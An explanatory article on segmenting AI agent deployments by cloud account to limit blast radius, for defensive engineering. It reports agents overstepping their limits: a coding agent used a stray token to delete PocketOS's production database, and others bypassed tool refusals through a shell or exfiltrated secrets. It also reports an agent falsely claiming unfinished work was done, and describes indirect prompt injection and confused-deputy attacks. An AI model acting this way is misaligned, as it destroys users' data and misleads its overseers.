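# Segmenting AI agent deployments by environment and account to limit blast radius

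## What it means to segment agents, and what it is meant to contain

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, calling tools with credentials that people have given it. Organisations use agents to write software and maintain the systems it runs on. Segmenting agents means running several isolated deployments instead of one, so that each can reach only part of the organisation's systems. The divisions usually follow boundaries the organisation already has, such as those between test and live systems, between business units, or around data that a regulator treats differently. Segmentation limits the damage when an agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it, but it does little to make either event less likely.

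### How an agent acts on a computer system

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that repeatedly call tools on behalf of a user, who states the task in ordinary language. The model only produces text, some of which is a request to run a tool, such as a search, a database query or a command. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next request.

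A coding agent has tools for reading and editing files, running tests and proposing changes to a codebase. An operations agent has tools for inspecting running infrastructure (servers, databases, networks) and sometimes for changing it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists four steps that its operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent, takes after an incident. The agent maps the resources and their dependencies, compares telemetry (logs, metrics and traces), reviews recent deployments and configuration changes, and then forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them by querying more data.

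All of this requires access, which agents get through credentials. These are the tokens, keys and passwords that prove identity to a system. A database checks the credential sent with a query but not the reasoning that led to the query.

A cloud account is a container for a customer's resources, with its own permissions and bill. The nearest equivalent on Microsoft's Azure is a subscription. An environment is a copy of a system that a company keeps for one purpose. Developers try out changes in development, test them in staging before release, and serve customers from production. Development, staging and test environments are together called non-production. Many companies give each environment its own account, and therefore its own permissions.

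A role is a named set of permissions that a person or an agent can take on, usually for a limited time. Roles also let an agent move from one account into another. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* recommends that the administrator of each account add a statement there that trusts the agent's role in a central account. The agent can then take on a role in the trusting account and use that role's permissions. It can't enter an account this way without such a statement. An agent with trusted roles in ten accounts can enter all ten, even when its current task concerns only one.

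### Blast radius

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an agent's blast radius as everything one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorisation decision is necessary. The definition covers what the agent could do, so permission to delete a database counts even if the agent has never used it. If the agent can only propose a deletion and a person must approve it, the deletion lies outside the radius, provided the database or cloud platform enforces the approval.

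Jarmak derives an agent's blast radius from its effective capabilities: its credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints and delegated tokens, along with any service that will act on its behalf. The agent's job description is a poor guide to this radius. In the PocketOS deletion of spring 2026, for instance, one credential gave access to both a live database and its backups. Telling the agent in its prompt never to touch production removes none of these capabilities, because the process still holds the same credentials.

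Christodorescu and colleagues explain why such instructions make weak barriers. A processor that blocks the execution of data in a protected region of memory blocks it every time. A model told never to do something complies with some probability, which depends on input that an attacker may get to choose. In their example, a model correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give at least one success with a probability of about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that. Warnings in the prompt are still worth having because they reduce the number of bad requests, but the system that receives a bad request has to limit what it can do.

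### Three harms

An agent can destroy or alter things, for example by deleting a database, changing a firewall rule or rolling back the wrong service. To limit this, Jarmak proposes making the agent's ordinary access read-only and requiring a separate, short-lived authorisation for each kind of write, limited to one named target.

An agent with read-only access can still cause a serious data breach, because anything it can read can leave the organisation in its output or in a request to an outside tool. Production logs, for example, often contain customers' details and sometimes contain passwords logged by mistake.

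An agent can also mislead the people who rely on it. Jarmak retells a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed an interrupted job, found a tidy workspace and a nearly finished task list, ticked off the remaining items and declared the work complete. Neither the earlier attempt nor this one had changed anything. That is one anecdote, but Jarmak also cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues (2026), in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agents' failures as failures overall declined. An operations agent that names the wrong cause for an outage does similar damage, because engineers start their repairs in the wrong place.

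Segmentation caps how much an agent can destroy or disclose. It cannot make the agent's diagnosis correct, and may make it worse if the segment hides the faulty component from the agent. That risk is the main argument for a single deployment that can view the whole system.

### Two causes

Some harm starts with the agent's own error. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require reboots. No attacker is involved, and the agent is pursuing its goal as stated, but the goal doesn't account for security.

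The other cause is hostile instructions in the data that an agent reads. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never addresses the agent directly. The text may be in a web page, an email, a support ticket or a log entry. Operations agents are exposed to this because they work from logs and tickets, and outsiders can write to both. For example, a web server typically logs parts of the requests it receives, and anyone on the internet can send it a request.

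Such text is hard to filter out, however good the filter, because an agent is useful only if what it reads changes what it does next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool's documentation, which must influence the agent's behaviour if the agent is to use the tool at all. They compare the problem to the one posed by programs that load new code while running. Web browsers confine that code and track where it came from, but agents do not yet have a dependable version of either safeguard.

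Completing a task does not show that an agent behaved safely along the way. Zhou and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark Jarmak reports, planted risks in 328 workspace tasks and ran 20 combinations of model and surrounding software on them, for a total of 6,560 runs. Agents behaved unsafely in 68.0% of runs, judged by signals the researchers had fixed in advance. In 66.22% of all runs, the agent both behaved unsafely and completed the task. Every task contained a planted risk, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary work goes wrong.

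After an incident, investigators may struggle to tell whether an agent made a mistake or followed instructions that someone planted. A segment's boundary works the same way in both cases, because an account that does not trust the agent's role refuses its requests.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest idea behind segmentation is least privilege, the principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out for computer systems in 1975. The American non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, which now recommends least privilege for agents.

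The principle is difficult to apply strictly to agents. The developer of an ordinary app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can know this until the user types the request, and the next request will require different permissions. Deriving a minimal policy for each task automatically, without letting hostile text influence it, is still a research problem.

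A segment avoids the problem by setting, in advance, a single outer limit that covers every task the agent might receive. Within that limit, the agent usually has more access than its current task needs, so narrower permissions for particular actions are still worth adding.

Agent segmentation also draws on network segmentation, in which engineers divide a network into zones and control the crossings between them, so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot move freely to the rest. Cloud customers extended the idea to accounts, so that a developer's mistake in the development account stays there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply it to agents. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent. Because the agent runs in a poorly segmented environment, the attacker then moves to neighbouring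 agents that handle billing and refunds.

MITRE added "Segmentation of AI Agent Components" to its catalogue in November 2025. The entry recommends security boundaries around an agent's tools and data sources so that a compromise does not spread. Examples include isolated containers, sandboxes for running code and limits on how often an agent may call a tool. This advice about the parts of an agent system supports containment in general, but it does not cover whether a company should have separate agents for development and production.

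### The Agent Space, a segment in a commercial product

AWS sells its operations agent with built-in segments called Agent Spaces. (By December 2026 it had renamed the product AWS Ops Agent but kept the term "Agent Spaces".) AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?* describes each one as an independent deployment. An administrator decides which accounts it may reach, which outside tools it connects to and which people may use it. Dedicated roles grant access to the chosen accounts only. Investigations, incident history and recommendations stay within the Agent Space that produced them.

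The list of users matters as much as the list of accounts. A person with few permissions can sometimes get a more powerful agent to do what they could not do directly. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent with broad rights to install patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

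According to AWS, the agent can also act on infrastructure. It proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, and nothing runs until a person approves. Under Jarmak's definition, the blast radius excludes changes that require effective approval of this kind but includes everything the agent can read without approval. A deployment that limits destructive changes this way can therefore still have a large blast radius for disclosure.

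Agent Spaces are not completely isolated from one another. When an incident crosses team boundaries, a lead Agent Space can coordinate the investigation with others over links that permit only the actions needed for coordination. An earlier version of AWS's documentation also said that all Agent Spaces in an AWS account shared that account's credentials for outside services such as GitHub. These descriptions come from the vendor, so a customer would want to test the separation before relying on it.

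### An invented retailer

The example here is an invented online retailer with two business units. Shop runs the website and the catalogue. Payments takes customers' money and has a separate production account for the European Union, where different rules apply to the data. Both units depend on shared services: a network hub, a central log store, and the deployment pipeline that installs new software. The retailer has ten accounts and 48 important resources, meaning databases, services, storage and keys whose loss, alteration or exposure would hurt the business.

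| Part of the company | Account | Important resources |
|---|---|---:|
| Shop | Development | 4 |
| Shop | Staging | 4 |
| Shop | Production | 12 |
| Payments | Development | 3 |
| Payments | Staging | 3 |
| Payments | Production | 10 |
| Payments | EU production | 6 |
| Shared services | Network | 2 |
| Shared services | Central logs | 1 |
| Shared services | Deployment pipeline | 3 |
| **Total** | **10 accounts** | **48** |

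Of the 48 resources, 28 are in production, 14 in non-production and 6 in shared services. Each resource counts equally, although losing the payments database would be far worse than losing a test queue.

If the retailer runs one agent with credentials for every account, a single mistake or hostile log entry can affect up to 48 resources. Confining an agent to Shop's development and staging accounts reduces that to 8, but only if nothing in those two accounts gives access to other accounts. The deployment pipeline, for example, is only three resources, but it installs software in production, so an agent in Shop staging that could change the pipeline could reach accounts its own role does not cover. The central log store is a single resource, but anyone who can read all of it can read what Payments has written there.

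## Working out what an agent can reach

Before an organisation can draw a boundary around an agent, it has to find out what the agent can already reach. The agent's configuration shows only part of this, because an agent can use anything that the program running it can use, including access nobody meant to give it.

### Taking the inventory

To start the inventory, an administrator lists every role the agent holds and every role it can take on in another account, and notes which resources each role lets the agent read, change or delete. These permissions are the easiest to find because the cloud provider stores them as written policies.

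An agent's reach also depends on the most each of its tools can do, regardless of the tool's description. A tool that runs one fixed database query is narrow. A shell runs any command it receives, so it can do everything its operating-system user can do. Coding agents usually have a shell because they need one to run tests.

The administrator then looks for credentials that the agent can read even though nobody gave them to it. These can be in configuration files, old scripts, command histories and environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this ambient authority, meaning access that the agent inherits from its surroundings. The administrator should run the search as the same operating-system user as the agent, because a different user would see different files.

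An agent can use a credential only if it can connect to the system that accepts it, so the fourth item is network routes. The list should include the public internet, because most cloud providers' control interfaces are there. It should also include internal services that trust any request from the company's network, since an agent needs no credential for those.

Some services will act for the agent with permissions of their own. Goel's example is a deployment pipeline. The agent may run in a locked-down container, but the jobs it triggers run elsewhere, often with production credentials. (Shared services of this sort are also the usual way that one segment stays connected to another.)

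The last item is anything that can issue new credentials. On AWS, a role with permission to create access keys for other users can create and use a key for an administrator's account. Permission to edit another role's trust policy or read the company's password vault has much the same effect.

One pass through the list is rarely enough, because each credential or service the administrator finds has its own permissions. The administrator therefore goes through the list again from each new finding and stops when a pass turns up nothing new. For example, the first pass for the retailer's Shop non-production agent might turn up a key to the deployment pipeline in a build script. A second pass, starting from the pipeline, would then show that the agent can reach production.

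### Why a list of tools falls short

A coding agent's prompt might name three tools: one to read files, one to edit them and one to run commands. A team that checked only this list would miss every credential in the files and every system those credentials open, so it could overlook a way for the agent to delete a production database. It would also trust the limits of each tool too much.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Access checks applied to individual tools, not to the agent's process as a whole. If the file tool refused to write to a location, the agent could make the same write through the shell. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job, inherited their parent's permissions. A sandbox around the entire agent does narrow its reach, so it belongs in the inventory as a limit, but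 a refusal built into one tool does not belong there if another tool can do the same thing.

Goel tested what an agent does with access it doesn't need. The agent had five tools and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Goel ran it ten times in each of four scenarios, with no defences in place. In one scenario, it used the shell in 4 of 10 runs for a task that needed only file access. In all ten runs of another, it accessed secrets through environment variables, and in all ten runs of a third, pipeline scripts sent secrets out. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these behaviours and ran each only ten times, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, but the results show that an agent may use access that isn't on its list of tools.

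### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database's contents. It looked for an API token, a credential that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request,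 which deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It is safer to treat this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, as more generated text that may not describe what led to the action. The deletion request is consistent with the explanation, however, because it contained the volume's identifier but nothing to indicate which environment the volume served.

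Railway published its side four days after the deletion, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which agrees on the main facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token had access to the whole account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for any program with a valid token. The same deletion made through Railway's web dashboard would have been reversible for 48 hours.

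Railway's staff already knew about that difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The post doesn't mention an agent. A person can still pick the wrong identifier even if, as Abdelwahab argues, people know that production and staging mean different things and agents don't.

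The two sides disagreed about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who have not set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard because the API call had also deleted the backup records.

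Both descriptions can be accurate. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and those are the backups customers control. The off-site copies existed, but PocketOS could not restore them itself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible. The employee who answered the forum post on 13 April did not mention the off-site copies. For an inventory, a backup that only the supplier can restore is less useful than one the customer can restore. The inventory should count any backup that the agent's credential can delete as part of what the agent can reach.

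PocketOS spent that Saturday running on the three-month-old copy while Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane had posted publicly to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting for the right person to act.

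Within days, Railway changed its API so that volume deletions stay reversible for 48 hours, as in the dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups and will review how its token page explains each level of access. The undo period would have spared PocketOS most of its loss, but it doesn't change what the token can reach, and it doesn't help if someone uses a token to read data.

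### What Railway's tokens cover

Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed but the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious, so the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway's *Public API* describes the options, listed here from broadest to narrowest.

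| Token | What it reaches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Every resource and workspace the user can access | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace | A team's shared automation |
| Project | One environment in one project | Deployments, automation for one service |

Railway also offers OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons, for outside applications that act for a user. The user chooses which workspaces or projects to share, and the application never gets more access than the user has on Railway. Abdelwahab lists OAuth as the fourth and last layer, but it can still give an application broad access if the user shares everything.

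Railway advises customers to choose the narrowest token that does the job. For PocketOS, a workspace token would have helped only if staging and production had been in separate workspaces. A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, because Railway accepts a project token only for requests to that token's environment.

But PocketOS needed a token for managing domains, and a company's public domains normally belong to its production services, so even the narrowest suitable token might have covered production. Railway's documentation separates the three tokens by the resources they reach and describes no way to limit one to a single kind of operation, such as changing domains, so Crane's complaint is valid on that point. An inventory should record both which resources a credential covers and which operations it allows, since limiting one doesn't limit the other.

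### A formal limit on delegated access

Agents often pass work on. A person gives a task to one agent, which splits it up and hands the parts to sub-agents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines how much damage each member of such a chain could do and proves that the amount cannot grow as work moves down it. The definition is:

```
BR_max(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p_i) − β_consumed(p_i) }
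```

Here `p_i` is the member at position i in the chain. The person is `p_0`, the first agent is `p_1`, its sub-agent is `p_2`, and so on. `S(p_i)` is the scope delegated to that member, and `R(S(p_i))` is the set of resources within that scope. Each resource `r` has a score, `blast(r)`, between 0 and 1, for how much harm an action on it could do. `β_max(p_i)` is the member's ceiling on total harm, and `β_consumed(p_i)` is how much of that ceiling the chain has already used. The symbol ∩ means a resource must satisfy both conditions. The maximal blast radius is every resource that the member has permission to use and whose score fits within what remains of the member's ceiling.

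Muruaga computes the score as a weighted sum of three ratings: how many people or systems the resource affects (weight 0.4), how hard the harm is to reverse (0.4) and how sensitive the data is (0.2). In one example, a production database is rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so its score is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.88. A customer's personal record scores 0.72 and a shared team document scores 0.40.

Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used none of it. The database is within its blast radius if its scope includes it. Muruaga's default setting multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover, so a sub-agent starts with 0.7. The sub-agent cannot reach the database or the customer record, even if its scope lists them. The team document is still within its radius.

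The proof compares each sub-agent with its parent. A sub-agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and what its own role allows, so it cannot contain a resource outside the parent's scope. Its ceiling cannot be higher than the parent's, and everything the parent has already used counts against it, so its remaining allowance cannot be larger either. Any resource that fits within the sub-agent's allowance also fits within the parent's. Everything in the sub-agent's blast radius is therefore in the parent's, and the same argument applies at each handover.

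A sub-agent must inherit its parent's running total, or an agent could get round its own limit by delegating. A parent that has used 0.7 of its ceiling of 1.0 has 0.3 left, so it can no longer access the team document, which uses 0.40. If its sub-agent started from zero with a ceiling of 0.7, the document would be within reach again. The theorem guarantees only that the blast radius will not grow. Without a reduction such as the factor of 0.7, it may stay the same at every level of delegation.

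Muruaga tested an implementation on 99 chains of two to eight handovers, and all of them gave the expected result. This checks the code more than the theorem, which follows from its assumptions. A real deployment may not meet those assumptions.

### Credentials that nobody delegated

The theorem limits the authority that people and agents pass down the chain. In the theorem's terms, the developer in the PocketOS case was `p_0` and the agent was `p_1`, with a scope that covered staging. The production volume was outside that scope and so outside the agent's maximal blast radius. The agent deleted it anyway, using a token from a file. This did not violate the theorem, because nobody had passed the token down to the agent.

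The developer arguably did delegate the token by letting the agent read the files that contained it. On that view the theorem applies, but the agent's scope has to include everything the token could reach, which was the whole Railway account. A limit that wide is of little use, and nobody would have known to write it down without first finding the token.

Muruaga's design includes a possible remedy, a gateway between the agent and the systems it calls. The gateway checks every tool call against the delegated scope, so it would reject a request to delete a production volume, whichever token came with it. The design assumes that no call can bypass the gateway, but an agent with a shell and an open internet connection can send the request straight to the hosting company. The gateway then receives at most a call to the shell tool. To prevent this, the agent's machine must have no network route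 except through the gateway, and the gateway must inspect the traffic.

An agent's actual reach is its delegated scope plus whatever it can do with the credentials, routes and services it finds. Segmentation usually sets the delegated scope. An organisation discovers the rest through the inventory, and can reduce it mainly by issuing each segment narrow, short-lived credentials.

### The retailer's exposure

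The retailer can estimate an agent's exposure by adding up the weights of all the resources the agent can change. In this example, each production resource has a weight of 100, each shared service 50 and each non-production resource 1. These weights are invented, and a real company would base them on what it would cost to lose or repair each resource.

| Resources | Number | Weight each | Exposure |
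|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Production | 28 | 100 | 2,800 |
| Shared services | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Non-production | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| **Global workspace** | **48** | | **3,114** |

A global workspace that can write everywhere has an exposure of 3,114 units. A segment limited to Shop's development and staging accounts has 8 resources of weight 1, so its exposure is 8. In theory, the segment reduces exposure by a factor of nearly 400.

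Now suppose that for 1% of tasks, a token for the whole organisation is lying somewhere the segment's agent can read, as it was at PocketOS. For those tasks the exposure is 3,114, and for the other 99% it is 8. The average is

0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 3,114 = 7.92 + 31.14 ≈ 39

which is almost five times the figure on paper. About 80% of it comes from the token. This is an average of what the agent could affect, not a forecast of losses, since an agent that comes across a token will often leave it alone.

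The retailer should therefore limit access through forgotten tokens before it shrinks the segment. Removing half the resources from the segment would lower the average only from 39 to about 35. Halving the share of tasks with a token in reach, to 0.5%, would lower it to about 24. Restricting the forgotten token to Shop's production account would instead lower it to 20.

These conclusions depend heavily on the weights. If every resource counted as 1, the average exposure would be 8.4 and the token would account for about 6% of it. The token dominates only because a production resource counts a hundred times as much as a test resource. Most companies would probably agree that production resources matter far more, but few will have measured how much more.

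The 1% is also a guess, but the retailer can check it by searching a random sample of the workspaces where its agents run. The sample would need to be large, because finding no such token in 300 workspaces would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1%, and at 1% the average exposure is still 39.

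## Comparing one global workspace with several segments

A global workspace is a single agent deployment with telemetry and credentials for the whole organisation, so it exposes all 48 of the retailer's important resources at once. Organisations usually accept that exposure because outages are hard to diagnose with access to only one part of a system.

### Why an agent may need to see everything

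Services in separate accounts still depend on one another, so a fault in one account often causes its first symptoms in another. AWS re:Post's *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments*, by Lokesh Gupta of AWS's support organisation, describes an agent handling such a case, in which slow checkouts trigger an alarm in a business unit's production account.

1. The agent checks that account's metrics, the health of the containers that run the checkout, and the errors at the load balancer.
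2. It finds that connections to the database are timing out. The database is healthy and the firewall rules allow the traffic, so the agent suspects the network path.
3. It looks in the network hub account, which connects the company's other accounts, and finds that someone changed a route table eight minutes before the delays began.
4. It searches the central log archive and finds the command, sent at 14:52, that detached the database's network from the hub.
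5. It reports that maintenance work in the network account cut the route to the database.

An agent confined to the production account could complete only the first two steps. It would correctly suspect the network but could not confirm this or find the change to undo. Gupta offers the case as an illustration, so it shows how a diagnosis can depend on several accounts, but not how often this happens.

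AWS describes a similar fault in an April 2026 networking article. A payment service cannot reach a database in a shared account because someone attached the wrong route table during a migration that evening. Everything else connected to the hub keeps working, and the on-call engineer needs an hour to find the cause. AWS also notes that when a change to one team's infrastructure code breaks another team's application, the team that sees the symptoms often doesn't own the code that caused them.

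An agent that lacks information may give a wrong answer instead of reporting the gap. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) asks language models to identify causes and fixes from incident reports. Most errors were invented details or faulty reasoning, which the paper links to sparse context and limited outside evidence. In one case, a model correctly identified file uploads as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a configuration change in the load balancer that directs traffic between sites. The models worked from written reports, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents that can query live systems.

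A single workspace is also simpler to govern. It has one list of users, one set of connections to outside tools and one record of what the agent did. Each account needs only one role for the agent, whereas an account shared by several segments needs one role per segment. What the agent learns also stays in one place. Since June 2026, AWS's agent has stored the recurring causes it finds, according to AWS's *What's new*. With separate Agent Spaces, a lesson from a Payments outage won't help Shop's agent unless somebody copies it across.

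AWS has made this design easier to build. Since 19 November 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, customers have been able to connect all or part of an organisation to one Agent Space. The limit is 3,000 accounts. Customers with several instances of the same outside service, such as two Datadog monitoring environments, used to need extra Agent Spaces, but AWS removed that restriction for most services between June and August 2026.

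### What separate segments offer

The clearest benefit of separation is smaller exposure. With the weights used earlier, an agent that can change everything in Shop's production account has an exposure of 1,200 units, compared with 3,114 for the global workspace.

A segment may also help the agent reason, because it leaves out data unrelated to the fault. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant text draws its attention away from the useful part. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) point out that an agent that retrieves ten passages of 500 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) has 5,000 fewer tokens left for reasoning. They warn that too little filtering dilutes the model's attention and too much deprives it of critical information. They present this as a design trade-off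 and do not measure how much filtering is best.

For the same reason, AWS re:Post recommends one Agent Space for each service or closely linked group of services. An agent can use any account in its Agent Space during any investigation, so a smaller space produces fewer misleading leads. AWS also expects central monitoring accounts to bias investigations towards the account's primary application. Neither source gives figures for these effects.

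Separate segments also make ownership clearer. Each team can decide which alarms start an investigation in its segment, so other teams' alarms don't trigger work there. If a service moves to a new team, the old team can hand over the whole segment, including its history and settings.

Separate investigation records limit who can read what the agent finds. A report on a payment failure may quote customer data or describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed. In a global workspace, the company would have to control access to each report or let every user of the agent read all of them. Giving each segment its own users avoids most of this access control work. AWS lists differences in access and data location rules among the reasons to create segments.

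### Two statements about performance

AWS's public statements about how broad scope affects performance seem to conflict. In January 2026 guidance, AWS warned that an overly broad Agent Space causes performance problems because the agent has more combinations of resources to consider. But AWS re:Post reports that the product team found no performance issues in stress tests with hundreds of accounts in one Agent Space.

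The two statements probably concern different things. AWS's warning was about how investigations go as the agent's scope grows, and was based on experience with early customers and its own teams. A stress test usually checks whether a service keeps working under heavy load. Gupta doesn't say what the tests measured or whether the agent found the right causes, and elsewhere in the article recommends smaller scopes for better accuracy. The service could therefore handle hundreds of accounts while the agent's answers got worse.

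The product has also changed since January. In May 2026, AWS announced that the agent could map very large Agent Spaces faster and more accurately, but again gave no figures. AWS's limit of 3,000 accounts doesn't measure how well the agent performs at that scale.

There is even less evidence about the effect of the number of tools. In May 2026, AWS raised the limit on external tools from 40 to 500 per Agent Space but did not publish the agent's accuracy at either number. In January, it had advised enabling only the tools relevant to investigations.

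### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers test diagnosis on incidents whose causes they know, often because they broke a test system on purpose. They give an agent the recorded telemetry and check whether it names the right component. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, assembled 90 such cases from eight public datasets after screening 542 and removing those with flaws such as contradictory labels or no visible evidence of the fault. A case counted as solved if the method ranked a true cause first, which a random ranking did 5.5% of the time.

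With three mid-priced models, simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model solved 65–77% of cases, while published agents whose programs fix part of the procedure solved 16–53%. Statistical and causal methods that use no language model solved 6–39%.

One case shows how a limited view can mislead an agent. In a test shop, a configuration fault stopped requests from reaching the inventory service, so it reported no errors. The errors appeared in the shopping-cart service, whose calls to inventory failed. One published agent, FoA, followed a procedure that never read the logs and named the cart as the cause. Another, mABC, followed the chain of calls from the alert and also stopped at the cart. Using the same model, the three simple set-ups all named inventory.

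FoA and mABC had access to the data they needed, but their procedures kept them from using it. An agent without permission to read an account might make the same kind of mistake and blame the last component it can see. But an agent that could read only the cart's account might still have named the right service, because the cart's logs recorded refused connections to inventory.

Bi and colleagues also compared two simple set-ups that differed in how much data the model could access. In one, the model received a package of evidence selected by fixed rules and answered in a single call. In the other, OpenAI's coding agent Codex could search all the telemetry.

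| Model | Selected evidence, one call | Codex with all telemetry |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | 86.7% |

Codex solved more cases with every model in the table, which favours broader data access. But Codex could also run code and work in several steps, so that access may explain only part of the difference.

Looking at more of the system did not help much by itself. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol in place of GPT-6 Luna, Codex queried 12% of the components in an average case instead of 16%, and it solved 17.8 percentage points more cases. Raising the reasoning effort of the same model led the agents to query more components, but they gained only 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. If stronger models are good at ignoring what doesn't matter, broad access may reduce their accuracy less than AWS's guidance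 implies. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the agents had access to the whole system in every run.

The simple set-ups did worst on the 17 cases with all four kinds of telemetry (metrics, traces, logs and events), solving 52–71% of them. An agent that queried the data with SQL solved 95.6% of the ten cases that had only metrics. The two groups of cases came from different systems with different faults, so these results aren't evidence that extra data does harm.

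An agent can also name the right cause without investigating properly. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two applications. The best accuracy was 0.78 in one application and 0.68 in the other. OpenAI's GPT-5, by now an old model, named the right cause without gathering all the evidence for it in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, respectively. An agent confined to one segment could likewise guess that the network was at fault without being able to check. Engineers would still have to find the evidence themselves before changing anything.

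None of these benchmarks tests the same agent on the same incidents while varying only how many accounts it can read. The evidence shows that missing information can ruin a diagnosis, but not how much accuracy a company gains or loses by dividing its agent into segments.

### A break-even on accuracy

Without a direct measurement, a company can at least work out what would have to be true for segments to give better diagnoses. Let `q` be the share of a segment's incidents whose cause lies in an account its agent cannot read. Let `g` be the share of causes that a global agent finds, and `s` the share that the segmented agent finds when the cause is inside its scope. If the segmented agent never finds a cause outside its scope, it finds `s × (1 − q)` of all causes. It does better than the global agent when

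```
s × (1 − q) > g,   which means   q < 1 − g / s
```

Suppose the global agent finds 60% of causes and the segmented agent finds 70% of those inside its scope (all figures in this example are invented). Segments then give more correct diagnoses only if the share of incidents that start outside the segment is below the break-even of 1 − 0.60/0.70, or 14.3%, which is about one in seven.

The break-even moves a lot with the assumed accuracy inside the segment.

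| Segmented agent's accuracy inside its scope | Segments win if `q` is below |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | never |
| 65% | 7.7% |
| 70% | 14.3% |
| 75% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 25.0% |

The top row is based on the assumption that a narrower view does not improve the agent's reasoning. In that case, segments cannot be more accurate than one global workspace, and the remaining reasons to use them are exposure, ownership and records. The argument for segments therefore depends heavily on the claim that a smaller scope improves accuracy, for which AWS gives no figures.

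The retailer can apply this to an agent for Shop's production account. Suppose 50 of that account's 200 incidents began elsewhere, 30 in the network hub or the deployment pipeline and 20 in Payments, so `q` is 25%. The segmented agent finds the cause of 70% of the other 150 incidents, which is 105 of 200, or 52.5%. The global agent finds the cause of 120, or 60%.

Now suppose the retailer lets Shop's agent read the network hub and the pipeline. Only the 20 incidents from Payments remain outside its scope, so `q` falls to 10%. The agent finds 70% of the other 180 causes, or 126 of 200 (63%). It does better than the global agent, although it can read only 17 important resources instead of 48.

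The extra accounts might also distract the agent and lower its accuracy inside the segment. It would still match the global agent if it found 66.7% of the 180 causes instead of 70%.

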